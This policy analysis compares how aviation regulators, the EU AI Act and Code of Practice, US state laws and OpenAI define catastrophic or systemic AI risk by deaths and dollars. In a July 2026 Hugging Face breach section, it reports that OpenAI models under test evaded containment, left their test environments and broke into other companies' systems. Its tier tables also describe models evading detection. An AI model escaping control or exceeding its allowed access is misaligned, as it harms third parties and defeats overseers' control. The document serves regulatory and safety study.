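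SB 1047 would have gone further, according to ASIS International, by barring developers from using a model commercially or publicly if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it could cause or enable a critical harm. This was an acceptance criterion, although it set no numerical limit. New York and Illinois prohibit large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the statement lists owners, addresses and contacts, and a company can file it regardless of how dangerous its model is.

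### Why 50 people and $1 billion

California's legislators did not explain in SB 53 why they chose either number. Their findings mention AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, which explains the list of conduct but not the casualty threshold. Someone may have given a reason in a hearing or committee paper.

In an analysis of an earlier draft, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that it added a revenue threshold, then $100 million, to avoid overburdening smaller startups. That is a reason to exempt small companies, but it gives no basis for choosing between a casualty threshold of 50 and one of 500.

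New York and Illinois seem to have chosen the number 50 mainly to match existing laws. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes how California's wording replaced much of New York's during the negotiations. Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that Illinois legislators modelled their bill on both earlier laws, hoping to advance a national standard. A shared definition makes compliance easier for companies that operate in all three states, but it is not evidence that 50 is the right number.

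Daniel Didech, the Illinois bill's House sponsor, compared it at the signing to the safeguards that governments built for cars, electricity and air travel, the Daily Herald reported. The 50-person threshold lacks the decades of service experience that support aviation's one-in-a-billion limit.

California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but this duty does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk. The agencies in New York and Illinois can recommend changes to any part of their acts in annual reports that begin in 2028 and 2029.

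## Systemic risk in European Union law

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, uses the term "systemic risk" for the gravest risks from AI. EU law sets no threshold number of deaths for these risks, and a risk can qualify without threatening anyone's life.

The definition is in Article 3(65), which appears in the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions. It has three parts:

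- The risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models.
- It has a significant impact on the Union market, either because the models reach so many users or because of negative effects. These effects may be actual or "reasonably foreseeable", and they concern public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model's developer through the companies that build products on the model to their customers.

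High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises as those models improve. On a literal reading, a model could meet it in 2025 and fall short two years later, while remaining just as useful to someone building a weapon. The words "specific to" also seem to exclude risks that much weaker models already pose, which is similar to OpenAI's "net new" criterion.

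The reference to the Union market could, oddly, exclude some severe harms outside the EU. If a model helped someone carry out a gas attack in Brazil that killed 200 people, the effect on European trade might be negligible. A developer would be unwise to rely on this exclusion, because the same model could help someone carry out a similar attack in Lyon.

EU law's list of negative effects is much broader than those in aviation or the American state laws. Suppose thousands of European companies sort job applications with products built on one model, and the model marks women down. Nobody is hurt and no property is damaged, but the model affects fundamental rights and the harm spreads along the value chain. This could be a systemic risk under EU law if it came from the abilities of the most advanced models, but ICAO's severity table has no row for it.

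The third part of the definition fits this example better than it fits an epidemic, which spreads by infection rather than through a supply chain. Weapons are nevertheless among the main risks that developers must assess under the EU rules.

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, the same two factors ICAO uses. But it does not grade the severity of systemic risks, and its only threshold is the word "significant". The examples in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 110*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, range from major accidents and disruption of critical sectors to the spread of false or discriminatory content. Unlike California's definition, the EU's does not list specific conduct, so it does not exclude honest mistakes such as the chlorine accident at the water plant.

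The wording above is from the Act as the EU adopted it in 2024. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), its most significant change was to postpone the rules for "high-risk" AI systems. These are a separate category based on a system's purpose, such as recruitment or credit checks.

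### Which models come under the rules

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model counts as a model "with systemic risk" if technical tools and benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities. A model also counts if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel.

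The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's threshold is ten times as high, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would come under the European presumption but would not be a frontier model in California.

Annex XIII of the Act lists criteria for the Commission to use in its own decisions, including the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the model's level of autonomy. The law presumes a large market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) object in *Catastrophic Liability* that it is unclear what, apart from the number of business users and the model's size, would lead the Commission to call a model high-impact.

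Computing power is a crude test of danger, but a developer can measure it before anyone uses the model. The FAA similarly sorts small aeroplanes by weight and engine type, then sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophic failure for each class. The EU requires developers of models above its computing threshold to assess and reduce risks, but it sets no such maximum.

### Identifying the risks

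The most detailed account of this duty is the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Expert working groups drafted the Code, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired one of them. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must meet the Act's requirements in another way. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act.

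A signatory writes a framework, as developers already do in California, and carries out a full risk assessment at least before it places a model on the EU market. It first lists possible risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. The Code gives examples, including major accidents, damage to public mental health, loss of privacy, harm to animals ("non-human welfare") and concentration of power.

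Under the Code, the signatory decides which of these risks are systemic by considering whether each could materialise faster than people can respond, set off other risks, be hard to reverse, or let a few people cause disproportionate harm. The signatory also considers whether the risk grows with the model's abilities and reach. These criteria do not include the number of victims.

Whatever this exercise produces, every signatory must also assess four specified risks:

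| Specified risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons easier to obtain or more harmful |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure |
| Harmful manipulation | Enabling someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers |

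California's list of conduct broadly covers the first three but has no equivalent of the fourth. OpenAI included persuasion in its 2023 framework but in 2025 dropped it from the areas it tracks.

### Estimating probability and severity

For each risk, the signatory develops scenarios, tests the model and gathers other evidence, such as incident records and expert interviews. Some of the tests must be open-ended, to find unexpected behaviour. The signatory then estimates the probability and severity of the harm.

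The Code leaves the format of the estimate open. It can be a single word such as "moderate", a matrix entry that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact, or a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros. Airline safety managers use the same kind of matrix.

But the manager would then look for the table that defines "high", and the Code has none. Each company chooses its own scale, so two companies could both report an unlikely risk with a high impact when one means sixty deaths and the other means sixty thousand. The AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) would have to read the scenarios behind the ratings before it could compare the risks.

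### Who sets the tiers

The signatory then decides whether the risk is acceptable. It defines risk tiers, which are levels of model capability, and describes the safeguards it would need at each one. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model can currently do, so that there is always a higher tier to watch for. For a risk outside the four specified ones, the signatory may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

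The developer sets the tiers, decides how to use them to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and has to justify that method in its framework. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that developers define the tiers beforehand, because this keeps them from adjusting their risk tolerance when a release is close.

That protection is limited because a signatory can update its framework. It must record what it changed and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. A company that moved a tier to suit a new model would therefore leave evidence, but the Code does not require it to get permission first.

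Aircraft manufacturers also have some influence over the result of certification. Boeing classified the MCAS fault as major, and the FAA accepted this, but the FAA had already set the maximum probability allowed for a major condition. Under the Code, a developer chooses both the categories and the risk it will accept in each.

Estimates of probability and severity can also have little effect on whether a signatory accepts a risk. The tiers must refer to capabilities, but including risk estimates in them is optional. The signatory must consider its estimates when it decides, but the Code does not specify how much weight to give them. Suppose a company estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that its model will help cause an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, which is an average of 100 deaths a year. The company could still accept the risk if the model had not reached the next capability tier and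 the company could defend where it had put that tier. A reviewer at the AI Office might find the defence unconvincing, but could not cite a numerical limit that the company had exceeded.

### The safety margin and the decision

The signatory must add a safety margin when it applies its criteria, to allow for errors in the assessment. The model may become more capable after the tests, the tests may have missed some of its abilities, or users may find a way around the safeguards. In aviation, by contrast, a safety margin can be the extra height or fuel that keeps an aircraft from an accident.

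For example, a developer might define a tier as starting when a model solves 60 out of 100 difficult virology problems. With a margin of ten problems, the developer would treat a model that solved 50 as having reached the tier. These numbers are invented, and the Code requires only an "appropriate" margin. The FAA's tolerance works in the opposite direction, since a calculated failure rate up to three times the limit may still pass.

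A signatory may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold the model back, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It must also act if it can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. This process is similar to ICAO's decision chart for the gulls.

The signatory must then explain its decision in a report to the AI Office. The report includes a detailed argument for why the risks are acceptable and the conditions under which that argument would fail, which the regulator can check later. For example, if a company argues that its model is safe because no outsider can switch off the monitoring, one outsider switching it off would undermine the argument.

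The company must send the AI Office its report by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office can allow another 15 business days if it believes the company is acting in good faith and the company sends a shorter version immediately. An AI model can therefore go on sale on the day the regulator receives the case for its safety, whereas an airliner cannot carry passengers until a regulator has approved its design.

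The Code lets a developer skip some duties for a model that poses no more of a given risk than an earlier one, such as giving outside evaluators free access to the model to study that risk. Among other things, the new model must score no higher than a "safe reference model" on suitable tests, apart from negligible differences, and raise no materially different risk scenario. The FAA also lets manufacturers compare some equipment with similar equipment that has a good service record. But an AI model can serve as the reference if it was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, the developer knows enough about it, and the developer has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Some of those models had been in use for only a few months.

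### Serious incidents and reporting deadlines

For harm that has already happened, the EU rules do have something like a graded scale. Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
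- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One death is enough, so an event can be a serious incident without coming anywhere near the scale that "systemic" suggests. The Code sorts these harms by how quickly a signatory must send its first report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
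|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or a model copying itself out of secure storage | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, or that a link is reasonably likely. The company sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The Code lists cybersecurity breaches separately, though the Act's definition does not mention them.

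The order of the rows reflects urgency more than severity. A company has eight more days to report a death than to report a permanently disabled power station, even if nobody was near it. This may be sensible, since the authorities might still be able to protect other power stations. The word "irreversible" is less helpful, because engineers usually restore the supply after a blackout. A company could argue that a week without electricity across half a country did not meet the two-day test, and wait to see which other row applied.

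This scale has a row for death, separate from serious injury, that starts at a single death. ICAO's severity table has no row for a single death. The same row would also cover ten thousand deaths, so the top of this scale is as open-ended as aviation's "multiple deaths".

The Code also defines a near miss as a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not. It sets no deadline for reporting a near miss on its own, but a near miss, like a serious incident, can oblige the company to reassess its framework or revise the safety argument for a model. This is the Code's best answer to the problem that aviation solves with its middle severity grades. For example, if a model nearly disabled a hospital but injured nobody, its developer might have to reconsider whether to keep selling it.

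### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

A company that sells the same model in the European Union and California has to satisfy both sets of rules. OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* for this purpose on 28 May 2026. It serves as OpenAI's framework under Californian law and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. OpenAI's own approach is still based on the Preparedness Framework, which has a threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

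In the new document, OpenAI uses "systemic risk" to mean both the European term and California's catastrophic risk. It defines the term as foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, "including" the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident.

The merged definition differs from both originals. California counts deaths and serious injuries together, while OpenAI mentions only deaths. A chemical attack that killed thirty people and seriously injured five hundred would therefore exceed California's threshold but fall below OpenAI's number. OpenAI's definition omits the European references to fundamental rights and society as a whole, although the company's description of manipulation covers interference in elections and democratic processes. The word "including" means the definition can still cover harms below the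 number of deaths it gives, but OpenAI does not specify there which ones.

OpenAI then sets three tiers for each of three risks. The table shortens its descriptions:

| Tier | Cyber offence | Weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives help no better than public sources, or material technical help with known methods of attack | Offers little advantage over a search engine, or minor help to experts | Completes complex tasks but not at expert level; deceives only in narrow tests that strongly prompt it to |
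| 2 | Gives small organisations substantial help, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Gives a novice meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, to create a known biological or chemical threat | Roughly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks; can reliably evade several methods of detection |
| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes a biological threat from start to finish without human help | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects; monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading control |

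For cyber offence and weapons, tiers 2 and 3 are almost the same as High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework. The loss-of-control tiers are newer, and OpenAI calls them exploratory except where they concern AI self-improvement. As in the Preparedness Framework, every tier describes what a model can do, and none mentions casualties. The figure of 50 deaths helps define which risks the document covers but is not used to decide which tier a model has reached.

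When OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in September 2026, it relied on almost the same description that the May framework gives for cyber tier 3. Astra has therefore presumably reached tier 3, the framework's highest cyber tier. The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, so OpenAI would need to add a fourth.

OpenAI defines no tiers for manipulation. It describes its approach as exploratory and argues that it can deal with many manipulation risks better by monitoring how people use a model after release than by testing the model beforehand. This is reasonable, since an influence campaign depends heavily on who runs it and how many accounts they control. But manipulation is one of the Code's four specified risks, for which signatories must define tiers. The Code also requires estimates of severity and probability for every identified risk, whereas OpenAI currently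 gives them only for the other three specified risks. Judged by the published summary alone, OpenAI falls short of the Code on manipulation, though the full version it must give the AI Office may contain more.

OpenAI decides whether to release a model by considering the tiers, the scale and probability of harm, and whether the safeguards are sufficient. As part of its safety margin, it may treat a model as having reached a threshold if it cannot rule that out. If the residual risk is above "acceptable levels", OpenAI does not release the model without further safeguards.

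As in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI sets no numerical limit on the risk it will accept. The Code would have allowed one, such as a maximum one-in-a-million chance per year of an incident with more than 50 deaths. The AI Office could then have asked for the supporting calculation. Without such a limit, it can check whether OpenAI followed its process and whether its reasons are persuasive. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for EU purposes.

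### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now request documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million.

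The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information the same month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The questions covered copyright, training data, safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

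etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) describes the Commission's concern that OpenAI models had used websites and communication channels against internal rules. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), citing an AFP report, quotes a Commission spokesman who told journalists on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

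The Commission has been slower to explain how much risk is too much. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists five sets of Commission guidelines up to July 2026, on subjects such as prohibited practices and transparency, but none covers acceptable systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from October, comes closer by interpreting the part of the Code on who inside a company should own, monitor and oversee systemic risks. It includes a checklist, but a company could complete it without learning whether a given risk, such as a one per cent chance of an epidemic, is acceptable.

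The European Commission is building its own secure environments for testing advanced models. In the Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office also invites experts to a workshop on "embedded" evaluations of models with systemic risk. These efforts could show more reliably which tier a model has reached, but the developer would still have defined the tiers.

As of early December 2026, no public decision seems to have found a model's systemic risk unacceptable. If the Commission restricts or recalls a model on that ground, it will presumably have to explain why the company's own judgement was wrong, and other developers would have at least one example of a risk that was too high.

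## The same events placed on each scale

Aviation, the AI developers and the legislators use different words for their worst outcomes, but most of their definitions can be compared by deaths and financial damage. The table lists the smallest harm that meets each definition, in order of increasing deaths. It includes the UK's National Risk Register, the government's public list of the most serious emergencies the country could face, because its scale covers disasters much larger than an air crash.

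| Definition | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| EU serious incident | 1 death | Serious harm to property, no sum given |
| ICAO and FAA "catastrophic" | 2 deaths | ICAO lists a destroyed aircraft, no sum given |
| California, New York and Illinois | 51 deaths or serious injuries | Over $1 billion in property |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | 51 deaths | $1 billion in property |
| xAI, 2025 | 101 deaths | Over $1 billion |
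| UK register, top grade | 1,001 deaths | Tens of billions of pounds |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | "Thousands" killed or gravely injured, read here as 2,000 | "Hundreds of billions", read here as $200 billion |

The table omits systemic risk in EU law and the definitions of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon because they set no numerical threshold. The amounts in the money column are not all measured the same way, since the state laws count only property damage and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts all economic damage.

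### The UK's National Risk Register

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) scores the impact of an emergency from 1 to 5. These are its example cut-offs:

| Impact | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 Limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3 Moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 Significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
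| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 | Tens of billions |

(Seventeen casualties fit both of the two lowest grades, presumably because of a misprint.)

The upper limit for deaths rises fivefold with each grade, so the register can give different grades to a coach crash, an airliner crash and an epidemic. In one of its scenarios, an airliner and a business jet collide over a city, killing everyone aboard both aircraft and others on the ground. This collision gets a 4 in the register and would get the worst grade on ICAO's scale.

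The register also specifies how bad an outcome the assessor should assume, which ICAO leaves partly open. Each entry describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an emergency, excluding highly unlikely versions.

Deaths are only part of the score, because officials assess seven kinds of impact, including effects on essential services, the environment, security and public behaviour. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), water infrastructure failure moved up to 5 in the new edition, published in July 2026, because further analysis showed much worse effects on essential services. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives figures for the new edition's "moderate" grade that match the 2025 table, so the cut-offs have probably stayed the same.

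The top grade, 5, still has no upper limit. The Record associates COVID-19 with more than 200,000 deaths in the United Kingdom, over 200 times the threshold for a 5. At the low end, the register leaves out events too small to matter nationally. A near miss in which two airliners pass within a few metres of each other would score nothing for deaths, casualties or cost, but at least two grades in ICAO's table could describe it.

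### Seven real events

None of the events below involved a frontier AI model, so none could count as a catastrophic risk under the state laws or be a reason for OpenAI to hold back a model. They are useful here only for comparing the size of the harm with each scale.

In December 2022, Hawaiian Airlines Flight 35 hit severe turbulence on its way to Honolulu. The NTSB counted 25 people hurt, six of them seriously. In July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214 struck a seawall while landing in San Francisco. Three people died and 187 were injured, 49 of them seriously by the NTSB's classification.

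Air India Flight 171 crashed into a medical college just after taking off from Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 241 of the 242 people aboard and 19 on the ground. Insurers expected claims of about $475 million. The deadliest accident in civil aviation is still the collision of two Boeing 747s on a foggy runway in Tenerife in March 1977, which killed 583 people.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed 2,977 people, not counting the 19 hijackers. New York City's comptroller estimated a year later that they would cost the city between $83 billion and $95 billion.

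On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Parametrix, which insures companies against computer outages, estimated that the outage caused $5.4 billion in direct losses to the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

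Countries have reported about seven million deaths from COVID-19, and in 2022 the International Monetary Fund expected lost output from the pandemic to reach almost $14 trillion by the end of 2024.

The UK column gives the highest score for deaths, casualties or cost, as though all the harm had fallen on the United Kingdom.

| Event | Deaths | ICAO category | Size threshold in state laws | UK score | OpenAI's severe harm |
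|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaiian 35 | 0 | B Hazardous | Below | 2 | Below |
| Asiana 214 | 3 | A Catastrophic | Above, if all 49 serious injuries count | 3 | Below |
| Air India 171 | 260 | A Catastrophic | Above | 4 | Below |
| Tenerife | 583 | A Catastrophic | Above | 4 | Below |
| 11 September | 2,977 | Outside the safety scale | Above | 5 | Above |
| CrowdStrike outage | No official toll | D Minor, for most airlines | Unclear, since much of the loss was lost business | 4 | Below |
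| COVID-19 | About 7 million reported | Not an aviation outcome | Above | 5 | Above |

The Asiana crash killed only three people, but its 49 serious injuries bring the total to 52, just over California's threshold. A court that defined serious injury more strictly than the NTSB does might count far fewer than 49. Under xAI's 2025 threshold, or the one in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, only the three deaths would count.

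The scales disagree most about the CrowdStrike outage. For an airline, aircraft stuck at the gate are a nuisance and impose some operating limitations, which is grade D because nobody is in danger. The outage's losses were more than five times xAI's $1 billion threshold, but they would have to be 37 times as large to reach $200 billion. The outage led British officials to add a "digital resilience failure" to the 2026 register. The guide's matrix gives that risk an impact grade of 4, the same grade the airliner collision had in 2025.

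### Whether an air accident has reached OpenAI's threshold

No civil aviation accident has reached the level of severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The two aircraft at Tenerife carried 644 people, so even if all 61 survivors had suffered grave injuries, the total would have been well short of the framework's "thousands".

The financial losses also fall short of OpenAI's threshold. After the two 737 MAX crashes, regulators grounded the aircraft for about twenty months, which cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. The crashes may be the most expensive pair of accidents in aviation history, but that loss is a tenth of $200 billion, the lowest reading of OpenAI's figure.

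An accident could hardly do much worse. The Airbus A380, the largest airliner in service, may carry up to 853 passengers, though most airlines fit about 500 seats. Two A380s carrying the maximum would have about 1,700 passengers between them, so a collision would have to kill several hundred more people on the ground to reach 2,000 deaths. The UK register mentions a collision between two of the largest airliners as a worse but less likely variation on its scenario.

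However, the claim is only true of accidents. The 11 September attacks used aircraft to cause a disaster on OpenAI's scale, and fewer than one in ten of the victims were aboard the planes. The number of seats limits the deaths in an ordinary crash but does little to limit the deaths when someone flies an airliner into a crowded building.

### Why attacks are outside the safety scale

The 11 September attacks and the Tenerife collision both fit the words "multiple deaths". But aviation handles attacks under separate security rules, in Annex 17 to the Chicago Convention, and the NTSB excludes the 11 September hijackings from its accident rates.

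One practical reason is that the likelihood half of a risk assessment is harder to estimate for deliberate attacks than for mechanical failures. An engineer can count how often a valve sticks, and inspecting the valve will not make it stick in a new way. A hijacker who learns that guards now search hand luggage may hide the weapon elsewhere or choose another airport, so the number of hijackings last year is a poor guide to the number next year.

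Safety investigators, police and security officials also need different things. Safety investigators want pilots and mechanics to report their own mistakes, so Annex 13 makes prevention, not blame, the purpose of an investigation. Investigators publish their findings so that other airlines can fix the same fault. Police want to identify a culprit, and security officials prefer not to publish an airport's weak points.

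Attacks can still be graded by severity. The UK register puts attacks and accidents in one matrix, and only the method for estimating likelihood differs. For an attack, officials weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the target's vulnerability. They look two years ahead instead of five, because malicious threats can change faster.

Even the register does not separate malicious events from accidental ones consistently. It has a separate entry for a malicious aviation incident, but lists pilot suicide as a variation of an accidental collision.

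An AI developer has less reason to keep the two apart. If a model helps a novice make a nerve agent, the developer has to consider both what the model can do and what the novice wants. The state laws also combine them, listing weapons, crimes and loss of control in one definition.

### How many dollars equal one death

The definitions with thresholds for both deaths and money imply exchange rates from $10 million to $100 million per death. For comparison, the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

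| Definition | Calculation | Dollars per death | Compared with $14.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, 2025 | $1 billion ÷ 100 | $10 million | 0.7 times |
| State laws and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | $1 billion ÷ 50 | $20 million | 1.4 times |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | $200 billion ÷ 2,000 | $100 million | 7 times |

The department's figure comes from what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk, and is not the price of a particular person. Suppose 100,000 passengers would each pay $142 for a safety device that lowers their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average the device would prevent one death. The FAA, which is part of the department, uses this value to work out whether a new safety rule is worth its cost.

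Whoever chose the round numbers behind the ratios in the table may never have divided one by the other. OpenAI's ratio does not mean that the company would spend $100 million to prevent a death, or that it would accept a death to save $101 million. It also does not show how much risk of deaths or financial losses the company would accept.

Converting deaths to dollars shows which kinds of disaster reach the threshold first. At the department's value, 2,000 deaths are equivalent to about $28 billion, so an OpenAI threshold that treated deaths and money alike would begin at $28 billion instead of $200 billion. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would fall outside OpenAI's definition, although at the department's value it would be as bad as about 7,000 deaths. OpenAI may well think that a death is worse than any financial loss, which is a respectable view, but its framework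 contains no argument for it.

At the US Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per death, the states' 50 deaths come to $710 million, which is close to their $1 billion threshold. The states count a serious injury as equal to a death, though, so dividing $1 billion by 50 gives $20 million per casualty. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) has separate values for preventing injuries.

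The amount of money treated as equivalent to one death can vary even within one scale. In the UK register, the lower limits imply about £1 million per death in the lowest grade and about £10 million in the highest, because the financial limit rises tenfold with each grade and the death limit only fivefold. The officials who drew up the table presumably chose the bands for convenience.

### The Hugging Face breach

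In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards and got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face. No deaths were reported.

The ratings below are the author's own judgement, by analogy in the case of ICAO, whose scale was never meant for computer models.

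| Scale | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO severity | B Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, nobody hurt |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | Probably not one | No known death, serious injury or irreversible damage to critical infrastructure |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | Would call for a first report within five days, if the Code covers these models |
| State laws, catastrophic risk | Harm far below the threshold | Models evaded control, but without 51 casualties or $1 billion in property damage |
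| OpenAI, severe harm | Far below | No deaths, and no loss near hundreds of billions of dollars |

The ICAO rating is the most open to argument. An assessor could choose C, for a significant loss of safety margin, if the damage at Hugging Face was small and people stopped the models quickly. B seems better because the models got through the barrier and reached another company, which had not agreed to take part in the test. An assessor who rated the worst foreseeable outcome might choose A, with a much lower likelihood, if, for example, the models could have got into a hospital's systems and disabled life-support equipment.

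The breach's status under EU law depends on facts that outsiders may not have. If the models seriously damaged Hugging Face's property, the breach could meet the Act's definition of a serious incident. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model that was not for sale, so a duty to report on models sold in the EU may not cover it. Even if the breach was neither a serious incident nor a reportable breach of security, it would still look very much like a near miss.

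Under the state laws, the breach comes closest to a critical safety incident, if there is evidence that the models deceived OpenAI and materially increased catastrophic risk. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception should probably not apply, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking and did not assign the models to break out of it.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, before the breach, OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. An airline would have given each earlier escape its own severity grade, perhaps a C or a D, before knowing that a worse one would follow.

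OpenAI has since concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone to contain its most capable models, and now adds monitoring and other layers in case any one layer fails. This approach resembles aviation's single-failure rule.

### What deaths and dollars leave out

Two events with the same cost can differ in how easily people recover from them. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update within about 80 minutes, and technicians had nearly all the affected computers working again within two weeks. If thieves copied the weights of a dangerous model, the immediate cost might be much smaller than $5.4 billion, but nobody could be sure of getting every copy back. OpenAI's framework and the EU Code both use irreversibility as one criterion for selecting risks, but it does not change an event's position in the tables above.

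The number of deaths also doesn't show who or what caused them. The two aircraft that collided at Tenerife had been diverted there after a bomb exploded at their destination airport on Gran Canaria. The Dutch captain then began his take-off in fog, without clearance, while the other aircraft was still on the runway. Lawyers could disagree about whether the bomb materially contributed to the 583 deaths. The same question would arise if a model gave a terrorist one of the hundred answers he needed. All the deaths would count towards California's threshold if that answer was a material contribution, and otherwise none would.

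Nonfatal harm is hard to place on these scales. The pandemic, for example, closed schools and left many survivors ill for months. The UK register covers some of this harm by scoring public outrage, disrupted education and mental health, and EU law includes harm to fundamental rights.

Finally, the tables give more weight to harm from a single event than to the same harm spread across many. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, usually one or two at a time, so hardly any crash would reach even California's threshold. In the worst years of the 1970s, airliner accidents killed more than 2,000 people a year, which would meet OpenAI's threshold if deaths from separate events can be added together.

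The UK government keeps slow harms out of its register for a related reason. The usual estimates of probability and impact work less well for harm that builds up over years, so the government assesses these "chronic risks", which include artificial intelligence, separately. If a model's bad medical advice killed one person a day worldwide, it would take five and a half years to reach 2,000 deaths. Under the EU Code, the developer would have to report each death in the EU, but in many cases it would probably never learn that the model had contributed.

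## How the choice of top category changes what is accepted

A top category can start at a low or high level of harm, and each choice has a drawback. Aviation's top category starts at two deaths, so a regulator who attaches one limit to it applies that limit to every larger disaster. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, so its strictest rules cover very few events and leave all smaller harms to other policies.

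### One limit for every larger disaster

Some safety regulators avoid a single limit by using a societal-risk curve. It limits how often events that kill N or more people may happen, and the limit tightens as N grows. A simple version is:

F(N) = C / Nᵃ

F(N) is the highest tolerable number of such events per year. The constant C sets the overall strictness, and the exponent a sets how quickly the limit tightens as N grows. A regulator who knows the exponent and one point on the curve can calculate the rest.

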